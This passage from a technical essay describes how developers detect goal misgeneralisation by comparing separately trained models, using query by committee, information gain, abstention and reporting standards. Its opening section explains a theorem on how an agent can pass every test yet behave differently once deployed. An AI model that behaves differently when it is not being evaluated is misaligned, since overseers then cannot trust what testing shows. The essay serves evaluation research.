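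Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time once the agent is deployed. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce passes every test, and so does an agent that can't find its way without them. The argument applies to both, so it doesn't depend on the agent trying to deceive anyone.

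The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which states that a suitable pair exists. That is plausible for a large language model, but this theorem, like the one by Friedl and colleagues, doesn't estimate how often training would produce the bad member of the pair. Tests can still find real failures and measure how often they occur in the tested situations. Evidence about a model's internal workings, or about which rules its training favors, could also distinguish between hypotheses when behavior can't.

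Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behavior can differ between evaluation and use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

$V$ is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any action or set of actions. $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes ($Z$) and whether an evaluation is under way ($R$). If $I(Z;R)$ is 0.02, no behavior can be more than 20 percentage points more common in use than in testing. But $Z$ includes the tasks themselves, so the mutual information is high if real tasks look noticeably different from test tasks. At 0.5 or above, the formula places no limit on the difference.

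Comparing models widens the set of tested situations, but the theorem still applies. Two models that match throughout ordinary testing and then disagree on a stress test are an actual example of the pair in the third assumption. If they agree on the stress test too, such a pair may still exist.

### From a disputed input to a question

When models disagree, the next step is to find what the disputed inputs have in common. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) automates part of this for image classifiers. It collects images that a classifier handles badly and looks for concepts that distinguish them from the rest. In nine runs on three datasets, it produced exactly the same confirmed image edits whether it picked those images using the correct labels or using low confidence and disagreement with a copy trained from another seed.

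A person still needs to check the suggested concepts. For the bird pictures, a model that links images to words produced sensible candidates such as "ocean", "harbor" and "forest". A language model that summarized captions also proposed "pirate-themed settings". It never suggested gender for the celebrity photographs because its instructions excluded the subject's identity. On another dataset, the available images all came from familiar locations and contained at most five errors per class, which left little to inspect.

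Once testers have a suspected cause, they can build matched pairs to confirm it and use the earlier checks for noise and lack of skill. Any remaining disagreement may still not concern the goal. For example, the developers probably don't mind which route an agent takes to the coin. To decide whether a disagreement matters, testers can describe the two outcomes to the people who set the task, without saying which model produced which, and ask whether they prefer one.

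Another language model is a poor substitute for those people if it may share the models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than that model, because shared errors counted as correct.

### Query by committee

People's time is limited, so developers should ask first about the inputs whose answers would settle the most. *Query by committee* is a standard method for choosing them. Several models vote on each unlabeled input, and a person labels the one on which the vote is most evenly split. Nguyen and colleagues measure the split by its *vote entropy*,

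$$-\sum_y \frac{v_y}{n}\log_2\frac{v_y}{n},$$

where $v_y$ is the number of votes for label $y$ and $n$ is the number of models. A four-to-four split has an entropy of 1 bit, a seven-to-one split has 0.54, and a unanimous vote has 0. After each new label, the developers retrain the models and repeat the vote.

Suppose four rules fit the CoinRun training levels equally well and the developers consider all four equally likely. The developers can ask a person what the agent should do in one of three altered levels.

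| Altered level | "Reach the coin" | "Reach anything yellow" | "Reach the end wall" | "Go right" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Runs past | Runs past | 1 bit |
| Yellow block on the ledge, coin at the wall | Runs past | Stops at the block | Runs past | Runs past | 0.81 bits |
| Coin and end wall moved to the left | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left | Goes right | 0.81 bits |

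The first level is the best choice. If the person answers "take the coin", that removes two of the four candidates, "reach the end wall" and "go right". The second level then separates the remaining two, but the third no longer helps because both rules send the agent left. If the person gives an answer that none of the four rules predicts, the intended rule isn't on the list.

A yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to remove more than half of the equally likely candidates, so narrowing 1,000 candidates to one may take ten or more answers. Most training sets have far more labels than that.

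Giving each model a vote, instead of each rule, can make the committee choose the wrong level. Suppose 98 of 100 agents run right and 2 seek the coin. On a level where these goals lead to different actions, the votes have an entropy of only 0.14 bits. A level with a difficult jump that half the agents fail would have an entropy of 1 bit, so the committee would choose it, although the answer would reveal nothing about the goal. Nguyen and colleagues avoid a similar problem by giving each group of equivalent decision trees a single vote. Testers could likewise group agents by behavior and give each group one vote.

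Noise is another problem. If a picture is so blurry that people would label it at random, the models may split evenly, but a label for it would be wasted. A better measure is the *information gain*, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the correct rule were known:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rule}}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{rule})\big].$$

$H$ is entropy. For the blurry picture, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For the first CoinRun level, each rule predicts a definite answer, so the second term is 0 and the gain is 1 bit.

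Learning which goal people intend doesn't by itself give an agent that goal. Developers usually still have to produce many training examples that reflect it, such as levels with displaced coins.

### Asking about neglected features

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies information gain to a robot whose reward is partly open. For instance, a person demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may reliably keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The demonstrations then give little evidence of how much that distance matters, and they may mislead the robot.

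The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distances to the laptop and to the person. The method has four steps:

1. Use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to sort the relevant features into those the person controlled well and those they left underspecified. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.
2. Build a starting estimate of the weights. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-controlled features, treats every weight on the underspecified ones as equally plausible, and puts the irrelevant ones near zero.
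3. Show the person two possible movements, chosen to maximize the information gain, and ask which is better.
4. Tell the person which features the robot is unsure about, so that they attend to those when they answer.

The second step automatically directs the questions at the remaining uncertainty. Almost all of that uncertainty is about the distance to people, so the most informative pair of movements differs mainly in that distance.

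In simulations with one or two underspecified features, this starting estimate improved the reward by 13.0% over a standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the starting estimate and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer.

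The explanations had a drawback. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the reward rose at first but fell as the questions continued, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the feature the explanation named.

The method depends heavily on the sorting in the first step, and the user study supplied the correct sorting instead of testing it. The method also starts from a fixed list of features. If neither the demonstrator nor the list includes the cat that walks through the kitchen, the robot will never ask about it. Comparing separately trained models could help, since they may disagree about a feature that nobody listed.

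### Choosing a head with a few labels

If developers have already trained several heads to disagree, they can use a person's labels to choose between them instead of retraining, as Lee and colleagues did with DivDis. Labels are most useful on inputs where the heads differ. On a yes-or-no task with two heads, exactly one head is right about each such input. Labeling inputs on which the heads agree doesn't help developers choose between them.

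A few labels are often enough to choose between two heads. Suppose the better head is right on 80% of the disputed inputs. If developers label five of these at random and choose the head that is right on most of them, they will pick the better head 94% of the time, compared with 80% if they label only one. The winner may still be a poor model, because both heads could have learned unintended rules. Developers therefore need a separate set of labeled inputs, including some on which the heads agree, to check the head they choose.

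### Abstaining where models differ

A system can also *abstain* on disputed cases and pass them to a person. This works better for a classifier that can wait for an answer than for an agent that has to keep acting, because when an agent stops, that is also an action with consequences.

For language models, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised a second model is by the first model's answer. If the second model gives the $T$ words or word pieces of the answer probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the score is

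$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

Two words with probabilities of 0.9 each give a score of 1.1, while 0.9 and 0.01 give 10.5. The system can abstain when the score is high. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The score can detect a confident wrong answer from the first model, but only if the second model doesn't share the mistake.

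*Pause and Reflect* (2026) shows how shared mistakes limit what abstention can achieve. It studies a method that combines several chains of reasoning and uses labeled examples to decide when they agree enough to answer. The method aims to keep errors below a target. For one language model on mathematics problems, with a target of 5%, it abstained on every question however many labeled examples it had, because too many of the unanimous answers were wrong for any level of agreement to meet the target.

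The labeled examples also have to resemble the cases the system will handle. When the researchers set the threshold on an easier dataset and applied it to a harder one, two of the models made several times as many errors as the target allowed. Resetting the threshold with 25 labeled questions from the harder dataset brought errors back under control, although the system answered fewer questions.

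### Why a vote doesn't settle the goal

Combining the models hides their disagreement without resolving it. If six agents run right and four seek the coin, a system that follows the majority will run right every time. It looks consistent, but four more coin-seeking agents would have reversed its behavior. The goal it pursues therefore depends on which seeds the developers happened to use.

Averaging reward models can produce a goal that nobody intended. Suppose one model adds a point for every ten extra words in a summary and another subtracts a point. Their average score doesn't depend on length, although the people who gave the preferences may have had a clear view about it. Asking them to compare two summaries that differ only in length would settle the matter, but someone who sees only the average wouldn't know there was a reason to ask.

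Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, use a more careful method than voting. They find the two models that disagree most, use labeled validation data to see which is worse on the disputed inputs, and correct that model. When they repeat these steps, disagreement often falls close to zero while accuracy stays competitive. They note that the method doesn't directly address a bias shared by all the models. It also needs validation labels relevant to the disagreement, which ordinary CoinRun levels wouldn't provide.

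One of their optional steps could even remove the evidence. If the models' average prediction strongly contradicts a training example's label, the step treats the example as an outlier and reverses the label. This makes sense for random labeling errors. But if all the models identify birds by their background, the few waterbirds photographed on land will look like outliers, even though those pictures show which rule is correct. Developers should inspect such examples before changing them.

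### What to report

A reader can judge a disagreement test only if its report covers the following:

- **Models:** the model class, the tolerance, the number of runs, what varied between them, and how many had separate pretraining.
- **Inputs:** how the testers chose the stress tests, and whether they did so before seeing the models' behavior.
- **Disagreement:** the rate for each pair of models, with the rate on familiar inputs and matched controls for comparison.
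- **Competence:** how well each model performed on the altered inputs under every candidate goal.
- **Sensitivity:** how many planted ambiguities the procedure found, how closely they resembled the suspected one, and how often it raised a false alarm.
- **Missed rules:** if the models agreed, how common an alternative could be and still escape that number of independent runs.
- **Resolution:** if they disagreed, what the disputed inputs had in common, who decided the intended behavior, and whether the developers retrained, chose a model, abstained or left the question open.
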